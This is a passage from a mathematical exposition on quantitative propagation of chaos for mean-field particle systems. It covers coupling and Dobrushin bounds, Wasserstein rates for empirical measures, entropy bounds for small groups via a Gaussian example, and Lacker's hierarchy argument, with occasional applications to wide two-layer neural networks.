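| 5 | 11 | 0.0028 | 1.2 × 10¹² |

At t = 1 the bound is useful and within a factor of four of the actual error. At t = 5 it is about 11 for a million particles, which is uninformative because the particles stay within a few units of the origin. Each extra unit of time multiplies the number of particles needed to keep the same bound by about e⁴, or 55. Increasing the number of particles from a million to a trillion extends the time over which the bound stays below 0.01 only from about 1.5 to about 5.

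The loss comes from taking absolute values. In this example, a particle that moves away from its partner is pulled back, but the Lipschitz condition bounds only the strength of the pull and ignores its direction, so the proof treats the pull as if it pushed the pair further apart.

A more careful proof can't remove the exponential if it uses only the Lipschitz constant L, because in some systems with that constant the error does grow exponentially. Let b(x,y) = x + y, again with L = 1, without noise and with standard normal starting points. The average of the particles obeys m′ = 2m, so the small random average at the start, of size 1/√N, grows like $e^{2t}$, while the average of the limit stays at zero. The gap between a particle and its partner is exactly $(e^{2t}-e^t)$ times the initial average, which for a million particles at t = 5 is typically about 22. By then the particles have spread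 over distances of about 150, so the gap is about 15% of the spread. Removing the exponential takes further assumptions, such as a force that pulls particles together, which are discussed with the bounds that hold for all time.

So a bound of this type covers times up to a multiple of log N. In *A review of the mean field limits for Vlasov equations*, Jabin writes that the best known time for noiseless systems of positions and velocities is also of order log N, and that the true time is conjectured to be much longer.

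### Groups of particles and averages

The coupling bounds positions. It is also one way of moving one law onto the other, so the same numbers bound the Wasserstein distance between the laws. Squaring the distances before averaging gives the form that Bolley (2010), in *Optimal coupling for mean field limits*, states: the mean squared distance between a particle and its partner is at most C/N, where C depends on t but not on N. For k particles the squared distances add up, so

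$$W_2^2\big(P^{k,N}_t,\mu_t^{\otimes k}\big)\le\frac{kC}N .$$

The right-hand side is C when k = N, so, as Lacker notes, the $W_2$ distance between the whole system and N independent copies stays bounded as N grows.

The coupling also controls averages over the particles. Let φ be a function with slope at most one, such as a neuron's suitably scaled output at a fixed input. The average of φ over the particles differs from its average over the partners by at most the mean distance between them, and the average over the partners differs from the integral of φ by a sampling error. Both differences are of order 1/√N. For a single simulation, Bolley shows that, under suitable hypotheses, the probability that the average over the particles differs from the integral by more than $\sqrt{C/N}+r$ is at most $2e^{-cNr^2}$.

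In all these bounds, the power of N does not depend on the dimension d. The constants can still depend on d, because s is the standard deviation of a vector and typically grows like √d when the vector has d coordinates with comparable variances.

### Dobrushin's estimate

For systems without noise there is an older argument, due to Roland Dobrushin, which needs no probability. It compares two solutions of the limit equation itself. If μ and ν solve the Fokker–Planck equation without its Laplacian, starting from different initial laws, then

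$$W_1(\mu_t,\nu_t)\le e^{2Lt}\,W_1(\mu_0,\nu_0) .$$

The proof again uses a coupling. We pair each bit of mass in $\mu_0$ with a bit in $\nu_0$ so that the average distance is as small as possible, which is $W_1(\mu_0,\nu_0)$ by definition. Each member of a pair then moves with its own solution, and D(t) denotes the average distance at time t. The velocities within a pair differ by at most L times the distance between the positions, plus L times $W_1(\mu_t,\nu_t)$ because the surrounding laws differ. That Wasserstein distance is at most D(t), because the pairing is still one way of moving $\mu_t$ onto $\nu_t$. Hence D′ ≤ 2L D, and so $D(t) \le e^{2Lt} D(0)$.

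So far no particles have appeared. They come in through a fact that Golse, Mouhot and Ricci (2013), in *Empirical measures and Vlasov hierarchies*, call remarkable: without noise, the empirical measure of N particles is itself a solution of the limit equation, in the weak sense that allows point masses. The reason is simple. A particle at x moves with velocity $\int b(x,y)\,\mu^N_t(dy)$, and that is precisely how the equation moves mass at x when the law is $\mu^N_t$. (For the identity to be exact, the drift must be the average over all N particles, the particle itself included, as in a neural network.) The finite system and its limit are then two solutions of one equation with different initial data, and

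$$W_1(\mu^N_t,\mu_t)\le e^{2Lt}\,W_1(\mu^N_0,\mu_0) .$$

The starting points can be deterministic, such as points on a grid, or depend on one another in any way, as long as their empirical measure is close to $\mu_0$. The coupling bound above, however, used independence to control the sampling error.

The identity fails when there is noise. Each particle has its own Brownian motion, and the random displacements of N particles don't average out completely, so the empirical measure keeps fluctuations of order 1/√N that the smooth Laplacian term doesn't have. *Propagation of chaos for Hölder continuous interaction kernels via Glivenko-Cantelli* (Holding, 2016) describes this as the obstacle that Sznitman's coupling got around.

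### Why the dimension enters

Dobrushin's estimate passes the whole question to time zero: how far is the empirical measure of N independent draws from the law they come from? Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, answer it for laws with enough finite moments. The mean $W_1$ distance is at most a constant times

- $N^{-1/2}$ in dimension 1,
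- $N^{-1/2}\log(1+N)$ in dimension 2,
- $N^{-1/d}$ in dimension 3 and above.

For the uniform law on a cube, the last rate can't be improved. If we divide the cube into about N small cubes with sides of order $N^{-1/d}$, then with a probability that does not shrink as N grows, half of them contain no particle. A fixed share of the mass in each empty cube then has to travel a distance of order $N^{-1/d}$. In dimension 10, $N^{-1/10}$ is 0.25 for a million particles, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10²⁰ particles. For neurons with 1,000 input weights, $N^{-1/1000}$ is 0.986 for a million neurons.

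The rate depends more on the dimension of the law than on the dimension of the surrounding space. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) gives the rate $N^{-1/d}$ for measures whose own dimension is $d$, and Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, discusses bounds that use a dimension of the measure itself. For a law supported on two points, the rate is $N^{-1/2}$ in any space.

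The coupling avoids this because the drift on particle i involves only the average of b($\bar X^i$, ·), a function that does not depend on the other particles' positions. For such a function, the sampling error is of order 1/√N in every dimension. In the dual formula for the Wasserstein distance, the test function can depend on the positions of all the particles. For example, the distance g(x) from x to the nearest particle has average zero over the particles, but its average under a spread-out law is of order $N^{-1/d}$.

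Smoother test functions have the same effect. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in $W^{-{\alpha}, p}$* (2025) uses certain negative Sobolev norms, which are weaker than the Wasserstein distance, to measure the distance between $N$ independent samples and their law, and gets the rate $C_d/\sqrt N$.

The two rates are consistent. Even with the coupling, the distance from $\mu^N_t$ to $\mu_t$ is of order $N^{-1/d}$ when $\mu_t$ is spread out in d ≥ 3 dimensions, because the partners' own empirical measure is that far from $\mu_t$. Using this distance to bound something smaller gives a loose bound. For example, Golse and colleagues derive a bound for the law of a single particle from Dobrushin's estimate, and it decays like $N^{-1/(d+4)}$. In dimension 10 that factor is 0.37 for a million particles, whereas the coupling gives 0.001.

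### What a bound covers that a limit does not

Kac's limit guarantees a small error for sufficiently large N, but gives no value for how large N must be. The coupling bound holds for every N, including N = 50, and can be computed from L, s and t. L comes from the interaction. Computing s exactly requires the limit law, but an upper bound is enough, and if |b| ≤ M then s ≤ M.

The argument also doesn't care where the error in the drift comes from. Suppose the pairs start at a mean distance e(0) instead of zero, and the system runs with a drift that is off by η on average, on top of the sampling error. The same steps give

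$$e(t)\le e^{2Lt}e(0)+\Big(\frac s{\sqrt{N-1}}+\eta\Big)\frac{e^{2Lt}-1}{2L} .$$

One source of η is the time step, because a computer moves the particles in steps of length h and keeps each velocity fixed during a step. Without noise, and with speeds of at most V, no particle moves further than hV in one step, so the drift is off by at most 2LhV. This adds $hV(e^{2Lt}-1)$ to the bound. For L = V = t = 1 and h = 0.001, the added error is 0.0064, twice what a million particles contribute. Adding more particles without shrinking the step would therefore reduce the bound only a little.

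Data sampling is another source of error. If b is an expectation over data and the training run replaces it with an average over n fixed examples, one can measure the difference at the partners, whose paths don't depend on the examples. For any pair of partners, the mean difference is at most η = s′/√n, where s′ is the standard deviation of b across single examples. L must now be a Lipschitz constant for the sampled drift. Fresh examples at every step need a finer argument, because the error in a single step is large and the total error stays small only because errors from different steps cancel. An error bound for a finite network has to account for width, step size and data together.

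The combined bound makes the errors from all these quantities comparable in a single run, such as one with N = 1000 and h = 0.01. Separate limit theorems, with N → ∞ first and h → 0 afterwards, give no error bound for such a run.

### Interactions that are not Lipschitz

The bound requires the force to be Lipschitz, but many physical forces blow up when two particles meet. A common remedy is to smooth the force over a small distance ε. The Lipschitz constant L then grows as ε shrinks, and it appears in the exponent of the bound, so 2Lt must stay below ½ log N for the bound to be small. Replacing a purely local interaction with a bump of width ε and height $\varepsilon^{-d}$, for example, makes L of order $\varepsilon^{-(d+1)}$. In three dimensions, with a million particles, t = 1 and all constants set to one, ε then can't be smaller than about 0.7, while the typical spacing between particles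 in a unit cube is 0.01.

Noise can help even though it cancels in the synchronous coupling, because it smooths the law $\mu_t$ and hence the average drift. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for singular $L^k$ interaction kernels with rates* (2026) still pairs particles with partners that share their noise and applies Grönwall's inequality, but it requires only that the kernel have an integrable $p$-th power (the title's $k$ is this $p$). The averaged drift is Lipschitz at every positive time, with a constant that blows up like $t^{-1/2-d/(2p)}$ as $t \to 0$. Grönwall's inequality still gives a finite bound if $p > d$, because its exponent involves only the integral of the Lipschitz constant over time, which is then finite.

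Holding compares the particles with the law of a particle that follows the finite system's own drift, rather than with partners that follow the limit, and then applies a stability estimate to the limit equation. This drift depends on all the particles, so the law of large numbers doesn't apply to it directly. Holding therefore proves a law of large numbers that holds for a whole class of drifts at once. The method requires noise, but the interaction need only be Hölder continuous, meaning that a change of size δ in position changes the force by at most a constant times $\delta^\alpha$ for some α ≤ 1. The convergence rate is slow, at $N^{-\gamma}$ for any $\gamma<1/(2+(d+2)/\alpha^2)$ if $\mu_0$ has enough moments. With α = ½ in two dimensions, γ is below 1/18.

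### The semigroup method

Mischler, Mouhot and Wennberg (2011), in *A new approach to quantitative propagation of chaos*, avoid pairing particles altogether. They follow the expected values of functions Φ of the empirical measure. Write $T^N_t\Phi(\mu)$ for the expected value of Φ at time t when the particle system starts from μ, and $T^\infty_t\Phi(\mu)$ for the value of Φ at the solution of the limit equation that starts from μ. Each family is a semigroup, which means that running for time r and then for time t is the same as running for t + r. Each has a generator, $G^N$ or $G^\infty$, which is its rate of change at time zero. The difference between the two is then

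$$T^N_t\Phi-T^\infty_t\Phi=\int_0^tT^N_{t-r}\,(G^N-G^\infty)\,T^\infty_r\Phi\,dr .$$

The formula uses the particle system up to time t − r and the limit equation for the remaining time r, and adds up the error introduced by each change in the switching time.

Two estimates make the right-hand side small. A consistency estimate shows that the generators nearly agree on smooth functions. For the noisy particles of this section, with the average taken over all N, and $\Phi(\mu)=(\int\varphi\,d\mu)^2$, one can compute the difference:

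$$(G^N-G^\infty)\Phi(\mu^N)=\frac2N\int|\nabla\varphi|^2\,d\mu^N .$$

The noise causes this difference, which vanishes like 1/N. The harder half is the stability estimate, which has to show that $T^\infty_r\Phi$ is still smooth, meaning that the solution of the limit equation depends smoothly on its initial law. F. Alberto Grünbaum had proposed the same approach to the Boltzmann equation decades earlier, but the proof remained incomplete because it lacked such an estimate.

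The method doesn't need the particles to share noise with anything, so it also covers systems that jump. Mischler and colleagues apply it to a model of granular gas in which particles both collide and diffuse, and for which coupling appears to fail. For McKean–Vlasov diffusions, they accept a slower rate than coupling's 1/√N in exchange for this generality. Part of the error is still the distance between N random starting points and the law they come from, so, as Lacker points out, the estimate gets worse as the dimension grows.

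## Why do equivalent limits have different rates?

By Sznitman's equivalence, small groups of particles become independent exactly when the empirical measure converges to the limit law. The equivalence only concerns whether the two errors tend to zero, so they can do so at very different rates. The coupling argument keeps each particle within about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its partner in every dimension, while the empirical measure of the same particles stays about $N^{-1/d}$ away from the limit law. Arnese and Lacker (2026), in *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games*, call the two formulations "quite different quantitatively" and write that it remains unclear how to turn a sharp bound of one kind into a sharp bound of the other.

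If the particles are exactly independent, every group of k has law $\mu^{\otimes k}$, so the error for groups is zero at every N, but the empirical measure still has a sampling error of about $N^{-1/d}$. No inequality can therefore bound the error of the empirical measure by the error for groups alone. Hauray and Mischler prove that the Wasserstein error of the empirical measure is at most a constant times (error for pairs + 1/N)$^\gamma$, for any γ below 1/(d+1) if the laws have enough finite moments. In ten dimensions, a pair error of 1/N gives a bound of roughly $N^{-1/11}$, or 0.28 for a million particles. The true value is about $N^{-1/10}$, or 0.25, so the inequality loses little here.

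Passing in the opposite direction, from the empirical measure to k particles, loses more accuracy. Lacker notes that the natural way of doing this gives a bound no better than order $kN^{-1/d}$. For one particle among a million in ten dimensions, that is about 0.25, while the law of a single particle is typically within order $1/N$, or 0.000001, of its limit.

### Local and global, strong and weak

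A local bound concerns k particles at a time, and a global bound concerns all N, through either their joint law or their empirical measure. Independently of this, a strong bound controls the particles' positions or laws, and a weak bound controls chosen averages, such as a network's output at one input. (Some authors use "strong" for the mode of convergence instead. Lacker (2018), in *On a strong form of propagation of chaos for McKean-Vlasov equations*, shows that the law of any k particles converges in total variation, which is stronger than weak convergence, but the result has no rate for k particles.)

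The table gives typical sizes at a fixed time for noisy particles that start independently and interact smoothly. The last column gives the same quantity for particles that don't interact.

| Error | Kind of bound | Typical size | Without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance from the empirical measure to the limit law, d ≥ 3 | global, strong | $N^{-1/d}$ | $N^{-1/d}$ |
| Joint law of all N particles, in relative entropy or squared $W_2$ | global, strong | order 1 | 0 |
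| Joint law of k particles, in relative entropy or squared $W_2$ | local, strong | $(k/N)^2$ | 0 |
| Joint law of k particles, in total variation | local, strong | k/N | 0 |
| Average of one function over the particles, in a single run | global, weak | 1/√N | 1/√N |
| Expected value of a smooth function of the empirical measure | global, weak | 1/N | 1/N, or 0 if the function is linear |

The last column separates two sources of error. The empirical measure differs from the limit law mainly because it is a finite sample, and *Sharp uniform-in-time propagation of chaos* (Lacker and Le Flem, 2022) recalls that the coupling gives it the same convergence rate as the empirical measure of independent particles. The joint laws contain no sampling error, so the three middle rows measure only the dependence that the interaction creates.

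### From all the particles to a few

Until recently, most proofs of entropy bounds for k particles started from the joint law of all N. Divide the particles into m groups of size k, where m is N/k rounded down, and ignore any left over. Let Q be the joint law of the particles in these groups, and write $P^{k,N}$ for the law of one group, which is the same for each by exchangeability. The density of Q relative to the product law $\mu^{\otimes mk}$ factors into its density relative to m independent groups and the density of each group relative to $\mu^{\otimes k}$. Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives

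$$H(Q\,|\,\mu^{\otimes mk})=m\,H(P^{k,N}|\,\mu^{\otimes k})+H\big(Q\,|\,(P^{k,N})^{\otimes m}\big).$$

The last term measures the dependence between groups and is never negative. Dropping it, and using the fact that leaving out particles can't increase relative entropy, gives the subadditivity inequality

$$H(P^{k,N}|\,\mu^{\otimes k})\le\frac1{\lfloor N/k\rfloor}\,H(P^{N,N}|\,\mu^{\otimes N}).$$

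Ren and Wang (2024) state the bound in this form in *Size of chaos for Gibbs measures of mean field interacting diffusions*. Lacker uses the slightly larger factor 2k/N. With his factor, if the entropy of all N particles is at most a constant C, then k particles have entropy at most 2Ck/N, and Pinsker's inequality bounds their total variation distance by √(Ck/N).

This falls short of the rates in the table, $(k/N)^2$ and k/N. In most cases a better global bound can't close the gap, because the entropy of the whole system doesn't tend to zero. Lacker and Le Flem point out that order 1 for all the particles and $(k/N)^2$ for k of them are both typically sharp. The loss must then come from the term dropped in the inequality.

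### A Gaussian example

Take particles on a line, and let each feel a pull towards the origin and a pull of strength c towards the average $\bar X$ of all N:

$$dX^i_t=-X^i_t\,dt-c\,(X^i_t-\bar X_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB^i_t .$$

When we average this equation over i, the second pull cancels, because the deviations from the average sum to zero. The average therefore feels only the pull towards the origin, and in the stationary state √N times the average has variance 1. Now take any other combination of the particles whose weights sum to zero and whose squared weights sum to one. It feels both pulls, so its stationary variance is 1/(1+c). Only one matrix has these variances:

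$$\Sigma=\frac1{1+c}\Big(I+\frac cN J\Big),$$

where I is the identity and J the matrix with every entry equal to 1.

In the limit N → ∞ the average is zero, and the particles are independent normals with variance 1/(1+c). Multiplying all positions by √(1+c) does not change relative entropy, so it is enough to compare centred normals with covariances I + (c/N)J and I. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp propagation of chaos in Rényi divergence*, computes nearly the same example, with each particle attracted to the other N−1, which replaces c by cN/(N−1). The particles from the first section, which are not pulled towards the origin, also have covariance I + (c/N)J, with c = 2t at time t. In Lacker's example the particles repel one another, so the covariance between them is negative, and again of order 1/N.

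For k of the particles, the covariance is $I_k+(c/N)J_k$, with one eigenvalue 1 + ck/N and all the others equal to 1. The relative entropy of a centred Gaussian with covariance S, with respect to k independent standard normals, is ½(tr S − k − log det S). Here the trace is k + ck/N and the determinant is 1 + ck/N, so

$$H\big(P^{k,N}|\,\mu^{\otimes k}\big)=\frac12\Big(\frac{ck}N-\log\Big(1+\frac{ck}N\Big)\Big)\approx\frac{(ck)^2}{4N^2}.$$

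For k = N the formula gives ½(c − log(1+c)), which doesn't depend on N and is about 0.153 when c = 1.

Let c = 1, N = 10,000 and k = 10. The entropy of ten particles is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Subadditivity bounds it by 0.153/1,000, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, with the factor k/N, and by about 3 × 10⁻⁴ with the factor 2k/N. Both bounds are at least 600 times too large. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 0.00035 using the directly calculated entropy and by 0.0088 using the smaller subadditivity bound. The actual distance is about 0.00024.

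The difference comes from the dropped term. The thousand groups of ten have a combined entropy of 1,000 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.00025. The other 99.8% of the 0.153 is dependence between groups, which the subadditivity bound counts as dependence within them.

Another description of the same law shows why small groups hardly notice the interaction. Normal variables with covariance I + (c/N)J are independent standard normals $G_i$ plus one shared shift:

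$$X^i=G_i+\sqrt{c/N}\,Z,$$

with Z another independent standard normal. For c = 1 and 10,000 particles, the shift is typically 0.01. In ten particles, whose average fluctuates by about 0.3 anyway, it is almost invisible. But the average of all 10,000 fluctuates by only 0.01 without the shift, so the shift doubles its variance. With independent particles, the average lies within 1.18/√N of zero with probability 0.76, and with interacting ones the probability is 0.59. This difference doesn't shrink as N grows.

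The entropy scales as $(k/N)^2$ because it is quadratic in small changes of variance. The shift raises the variance of a group's scaled average from 1 to 1 + δ, with δ = ck/N, which gives an entropy of about δ²/4 when δ is small. At k = N, δ is of order one and the entropy is no longer small. Subadditivity gives only a bound proportional to k/N.

The rate extends beyond Gaussian variables. Ren and Wang prove a bound of order $(k/N)^2$ for the stationary laws of a wide class of particle systems, including noisy two-layer networks with pairwise interaction. Lacker proves the same bound for systems that evolve in time, using an argument that the next section explains.

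### What the faster rate gives for averages

A faster rate for pairs also improves the bounds for the whole system. In the variance formula from the proof of Sznitman's equivalence, the mean squared error of the average of a bounded function φ over the particles is a term of order 1/N plus a term that depends on the joint law of two particles. The second term is zero for an independent pair with law μ⊗μ, so for the actual pair it is at most a constant times the total variation distance between the pair's law and μ⊗μ. Subadditivity bounds this distance by order 1/√N, which gives a typical error of order $N^{-1/4}$, or about 0.03 for a million particles. The sharp 1/N bound improves this to $N^{-1/2}$, or about 0.001. Lacker gives this as a concrete benefit of the sharp rate. The argument works even if φ is discontinuous, such as the indicator function of a region, whereas the coupling argument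 of the last section needs φ to be Lipschitz.

Weak bounds usually concern expected values, in which the random errors of single runs cancel. In the Gaussian example, the square of the average is a smooth function of the empirical measure. Its limit is 0, and its expected value in the rescaled system is (1+c)/N, where 1/N comes from sampling and c/N from the interaction. Lacker cites several works that prove the rate 1/N for smooth functions of the empirical measure. Arnese and Lacker add that the same techniques can be used to expand the expected value in powers of 1/N. They also say that the weak bound is hard to compare directly with the bound $(k/N)^2$.

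These weak bounds require smoothness. The distance $W_1(\mu^N,\mu)$ is a Lipschitz function of the empirical measure, but in three or more dimensions its expected value is of order $N^{-1/d}$, not 1/N. Arnese and Lacker build a particle system in which this slow error affects every particle. All particles start at the origin of d-dimensional space and receive independent noise. Each coordinate of each particle also has a drift equal to the $W_1$ distance between the empirical measure and $\gamma_t$, the law of a Brownian motion at time t. The limit is plain Brownian motion, because the drift vanishes when the law is $\gamma_t$. But no N points come closer to $\gamma_t$ than order $N^{-1/d}$, so the drift is at least that large, and the relative entropy of a single particle's path is at least of order $N^{-2/d}$. In ten dimensions, with the constant set to one, this is 0.06 for a million particles,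 while 1/N² is 10⁻¹².

The problem does not arise for Lipschitz pairwise interactions, as the coupling bound showed. Arnese and Lacker also recover the rate $(k/N)^2$ for drifts that are not pairwise, provided they depend smoothly enough on the empirical measure.

### How large may the group be?

Kac's definition keeps k fixed. In *On the size of chaos in the mean field dynamics*, Paul, Pulvirenti and Simonella (2017) study the size of chaos, meaning how fast k can grow with N before the particles in a group of k stop looking independent. They give a heuristic argument for Kac's gas. Up to time t, a limited number of other particles influence each particle, and two given particles interact with probability of order 1/N. A group of k contains about k²/2 pairs, so the probability that some pair interacts is of order k²/N, and the group looks independent if k is much smaller than √N. They prove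 an error of order k²/N on any bounded time interval for Kac's gas, for a gas whose particles also have positions, and for a quantum system.

In the Gaussian example, much larger groups still look independent. With c = 1 and N = 10,000, the total variation distance between k particles and k independent ones is about 0.0024 for k = 100 and 0.023 for k = 1,000, and it reaches 0.17 only at k = N. The estimate k²/N already equals 1 at k = 100. One can see where the two estimates part by expanding the density of the k particles relative to independent ones. To first order in 1/N it is

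$$1+\frac cN\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j+\frac c{2N}\sum_i(x_i^2-1).$$

Each of the k²/2 pairs in a group of k particles contributes a term of size c/N, so the sizes add up to order k²/N. But the terms are uncorrelated and partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √(k²/2) · c/N, which is of order k/N. For such systems, a group looks independent as long as k is a vanishing fraction of N.

The number √N also appears in a general theorem that involves no dynamics. Diaconis and Freedman's *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) shows that the law of k out of any N exchangeable variables is close to a mixture of laws of independent variables. A mixture allows for shared randomness, such as the single coin toss that all the particles copied in an earlier example. In the normalization used here, the total variation distance is at most k(k−1)/(2N). The proof compares drawing with and without replacement,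 as in the proof of Sznitman's equivalence, so the bound is again small only when k is much smaller than √N.

This bound can't be improved in general. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, review the case of N different balls in an urn, where the distance equals the probability of at least one repeat when drawing with replacement. With 365 balls and 23 draws, this is the birthday problem, and the probability is 0.507. With 10,000 balls and 100 draws, it is 0.39.

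Diffusing particles almost never share a position, so repeated draws from their empirical measure can also be detected. If we compare 100 of 10,000 particles first with draws from the empirical measure, and then compare those draws with independent limit particles, the first step alone contributes a distance of 0.39, although the direct distance in the Gaussian example is 0.0024. Lacker similarly concludes that a large group of k particles seems to be closer to the independent limit than to k draws from the empirical measure.

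If each particle can take only a few values, repeats are common whether we draw with or without replacement, so they are little help in telling the two apart. For r possible values, Diaconis and Freedman's bound improves to rk/N. The relative entropy bounds that Gavalakis and colleagues discuss also improve when there are few values. For 100 draws from 10,000 particles, the relative entropy bound is 0.50 if the values are arbitrary and 0.00005 if there are only two.

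### Which bound answers which question

The output of one trained network at a given input is an average over its neurons, so its error in a single run is of order 1/√N. Averaging the outputs of independently initialized networks reduces the random part of this error but not the difference between the expected output and the limit, so bounding the error of an ensemble also requires the weak bound. With 1,000 neurons and all constants equal to one, a single network is off by about 0.03 and an average of 100 networks by about 0.003. Adding more networks does not reduce the error below about 0.001.

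A local bound controls how closely a few neurons resemble independent samples. Whether the neurons cover weight space, so that some neuron lies near every likely weight vector, depends on the Wasserstein distance of the whole empirical measure from its limit, which shrinks at the slow rate $N^{-1/d}$.

The largest weight in a network depends on all the neurons, and the standard bounds don't determine its behavior, because an error of order 1/N per particle adds up to order 1 over N particles. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 particles, the shared shift of about 0.01 hardly affects the maximum, whose random variation is about 0.2. Kolliopoulos, Larsson and Zhang (2022) prove in *Propagation of chaos for maxima of particle systems with mean-field drift interaction* that for a class of real-valued diffusions, the suitably normalized maximum has the same limit as for independent particles.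 They note that this doesn't follow from classical propagation of chaos.

Rare events need another kind of bound. If an event involving a few particles has probability 10⁻¹² in the limit, a total variation bound of 0.00024 still allows it a probability of 0.00024 in the finite system. Zhang uses Rényi divergences, which replace the average logarithm of the density ratio with the logarithm of a higher moment of that ratio, and so give more weight to places where the ratio is large. The subadditivity inequality fails for these divergences in general, so the proof works with small groups of particles directly. The result applies to stationary systems with sufficiently weak interaction, suitable log-Sobolev inequalities and enough particles. In these systems, an event with probability p in the limit has probability at most 2√p in the finite system, which is 0.000002 when p is 10⁻¹².

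## How is the best rate for small groups of particles proved?

The subadditivity inequality loses accuracy because it starts from an estimate for all N particles and divides it among small groups. Lacker's proof of the rate $(k/N)^2$ follows a group of k particles directly and compares it with a group of k+1, so it needs no accurate estimate for all N particles.

### The drift of a group

Let each particle have a drift $b_0$ of its own and feel the average of the others:

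$$dX^i_t=\Big(b_0(X^i_t)+\frac1{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}b(X^i_t,X^j_t)\Big)dt+\sqrt2\,dB^i_t .$$

Suppose we watch only the first k particles. Their drift depends on the other N−k, which we don't see. Write $\mathbb E_k$ for the conditional expectation given the paths of the first k particles up to time t. By exchangeability all the unseen particles have the same conditional law, so particle k+1 can stand for every one of them. The expected drift of a particle i in the group is then

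$$\hat b_i=b_0(X^i_t)+\frac1{N-1}\sum_{j\le k,\,j\ne i}b(X^i_t,X^j_t)+\frac{N-k}{N-1}\,\mathbb E_k\big[b(X^i_t,X^{k+1}_t)\big].$$

By a lemma from filtering theory, the k particles solve a stochastic equation whose drift is the conditional expectation of their true drift given the group's history, with new Brownian motions as the noise. The new noise is the old noise plus the accumulated difference between the true drift and this conditional expectation. Given the group's history, the difference has mean zero, so adding it to the noise doesn't change the law of the group.

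The equation for k particles therefore contains the law of k+1 particles, the equation for k+1 contains the law of k+2, and so on up to N. Kac's equation for one velocity in a gas had the same feature. Physicists call this chain of equations the BBGKY hierarchy, after Bogoliubov, Born, Green, Kirkwood and Yvon.

### Comparing k particles with k+1

Let $H_k(t)$ be the relative entropy of the paths of k particles up to time t with respect to k independent solutions of the McKean–Vlasov equation. Two diffusions with the same noise and different drifts have a relative entropy that one can write down, by Girsanov's theorem. It grows at a quarter of the mean squared difference between the drifts. (If the drifts differ by a constant a, the positions at time t are normal with variance 2t and means at apart, and the formula gives the correct entropy a²t/4.)

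To apply this to the group, subtract from the interaction its average under the limit law, $g(x,y)=b(x,y)-\int b(x,z)\,\mu_t(dz)$. The drift $b_0$ cancels, and exchangeability makes all k particles contribute equally:

$$\frac{dH_k}{dt}=\frac k4\,\mathbb E\Big|\frac1{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^k g(X^1_t,X^j_t)+\frac{N-k}{N-1}\,\mathbb E_k\big[g(X^1_t,X^{k+1}_t)\big]\Big|^2 .$$

The particles inside the group contribute the sum, and those outside contribute the conditional expectation. Since (a+b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², we can bound the two terms separately.

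The k−1 terms inside the group contribute at most $Mk(k-1)^2/(2(N-1)^2)$, which is of order k³/N². Here M is the largest value over time of $\mathbb E|g(X^1_t,X^2_t)|^2$.

The outside part compares two averages of the function b(X¹, ·). One is under the conditional law of particle k+1 given the group, and the other is under $\mu_t$. Lacker's main assumption controls such differences by relative entropy. There must be a constant γ such that, for every position x and every law ν,

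$$\Big|\int b(x,y)\,\nu(dy)-\int b(x,y)\,\mu_t(dy)\Big|^2\le\gamma\,H(\nu|\mu_t).$$

If |b| ≤ B, the assumption follows from Pinsker's inequality with γ = 2B². If b is Lipschitz in y, it follows from the dual formula for $W_1$ whenever $\mu_t$ satisfies a transport inequality, which bounds $W_1^2(\nu,\mu_t)$ by a multiple of $H(\nu|\mu_t)$. For b(x,y) = y − x and a standard normal $\mu_t$, γ = 2. Shifting the normal law by m changes the average of b by m, and the shifted law has entropy m²/2 relative to $\mu_t$. Lacker shows that in general the assumption amounts to Gaussian-type tails, meaning that the average of $\exp(\kappa|g(x,y)|^2)$ over y is bounded uniformly in x for some κ > 0.

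The chain rule for entropy now closes the argument. The entropy of k+1 particles equals the entropy of k particles plus the mean entropy of the conditional law of the extra one. So the mean of the right-hand side above, taken over the paths of the group, is at most $\gamma(H_{k+1}-H_k)$. With c = γ/2,

$$\frac{dH_k}{dt}\le\frac{M\,k(k-1)^2}{2(N-1)^2}+c\,k\,(H_{k+1}-H_k).$$

If $H_k$ is about $a(k/N)^2$, adding one particle increases it by about $2ak/N^2$, so the last term is about $2cH_k$. The entropy may then grow at a rate proportional to itself, as in Grönwall's inequality, with no factor $k$ in the exponent. Without the term $-H_k$, the exponent would grow with the group size $k$.

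### Climbing the hierarchy

The inequality for $H_k$ involves $H_{k+1}$, which is also unknown. Lacker solves it for $H_k$ with Grönwall's inequality, then substitutes the corresponding bounds for $H_{k+1}$, $H_{k+2}$ and so on up to $H_N$. The substitution stops there because there are only N particles, and the entropy formula gives the crude estimate $H_N(T)\le H_N(0)+MNT/4$, which grows with N and would be useless by itself.

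It does no harm because it enters with a tiny weight. Arnese and Lacker give a shorter proof that explains the weight. The expression ck(H_{k+1} − H_k) also describes a population of k individuals in which each splits in two at rate c, a model known as the Yule process. Let $Y_t$ be the size of this population when it starts at k and stops growing at N, and let s(k) be the part of the inequality that comes from inside the group. Then

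$$H_k(T)\le\mathbb E\big[H_{Y_T}(0)\big]+\int_0^T\mathbb E\big[s(Y_t)\big]\,dt .$$

The crude estimate matters only if the population reaches N before time T. The probability of this is at most

$$\exp\big(-2N(e^{-cT}-k/N)^2\big)$$

as long as k/N is below $e^{-cT}$. For k = 10, N = 10,000 and cT = 1 it is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the population has about 27 members on average at time T.

Until then the population grows exponentially, and the mean of $Y_t^3$ is at most $8k^3e^{3ct}$. The term s(k) is of order k³/N². So if the particles start out independent, $H_k(T)$ is also of order k³/N², with a constant that grows exponentially in T.

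### From k³ to k²

The extra factor k comes from a careless estimate inside the group, which treated k−1 terms as if they all pointed the same way. Expanding the square instead gives

$$\mathbb E\Big|\sum_{j=2}^k g(X^1,X^j)\Big|^2=(k-1)\,\mathbb E|g(X^1,X^2)|^2+(k-1)(k-2)\,\mathbb E\big[g(X^1,X^2)\cdot g(X^1,X^3)\big].$$

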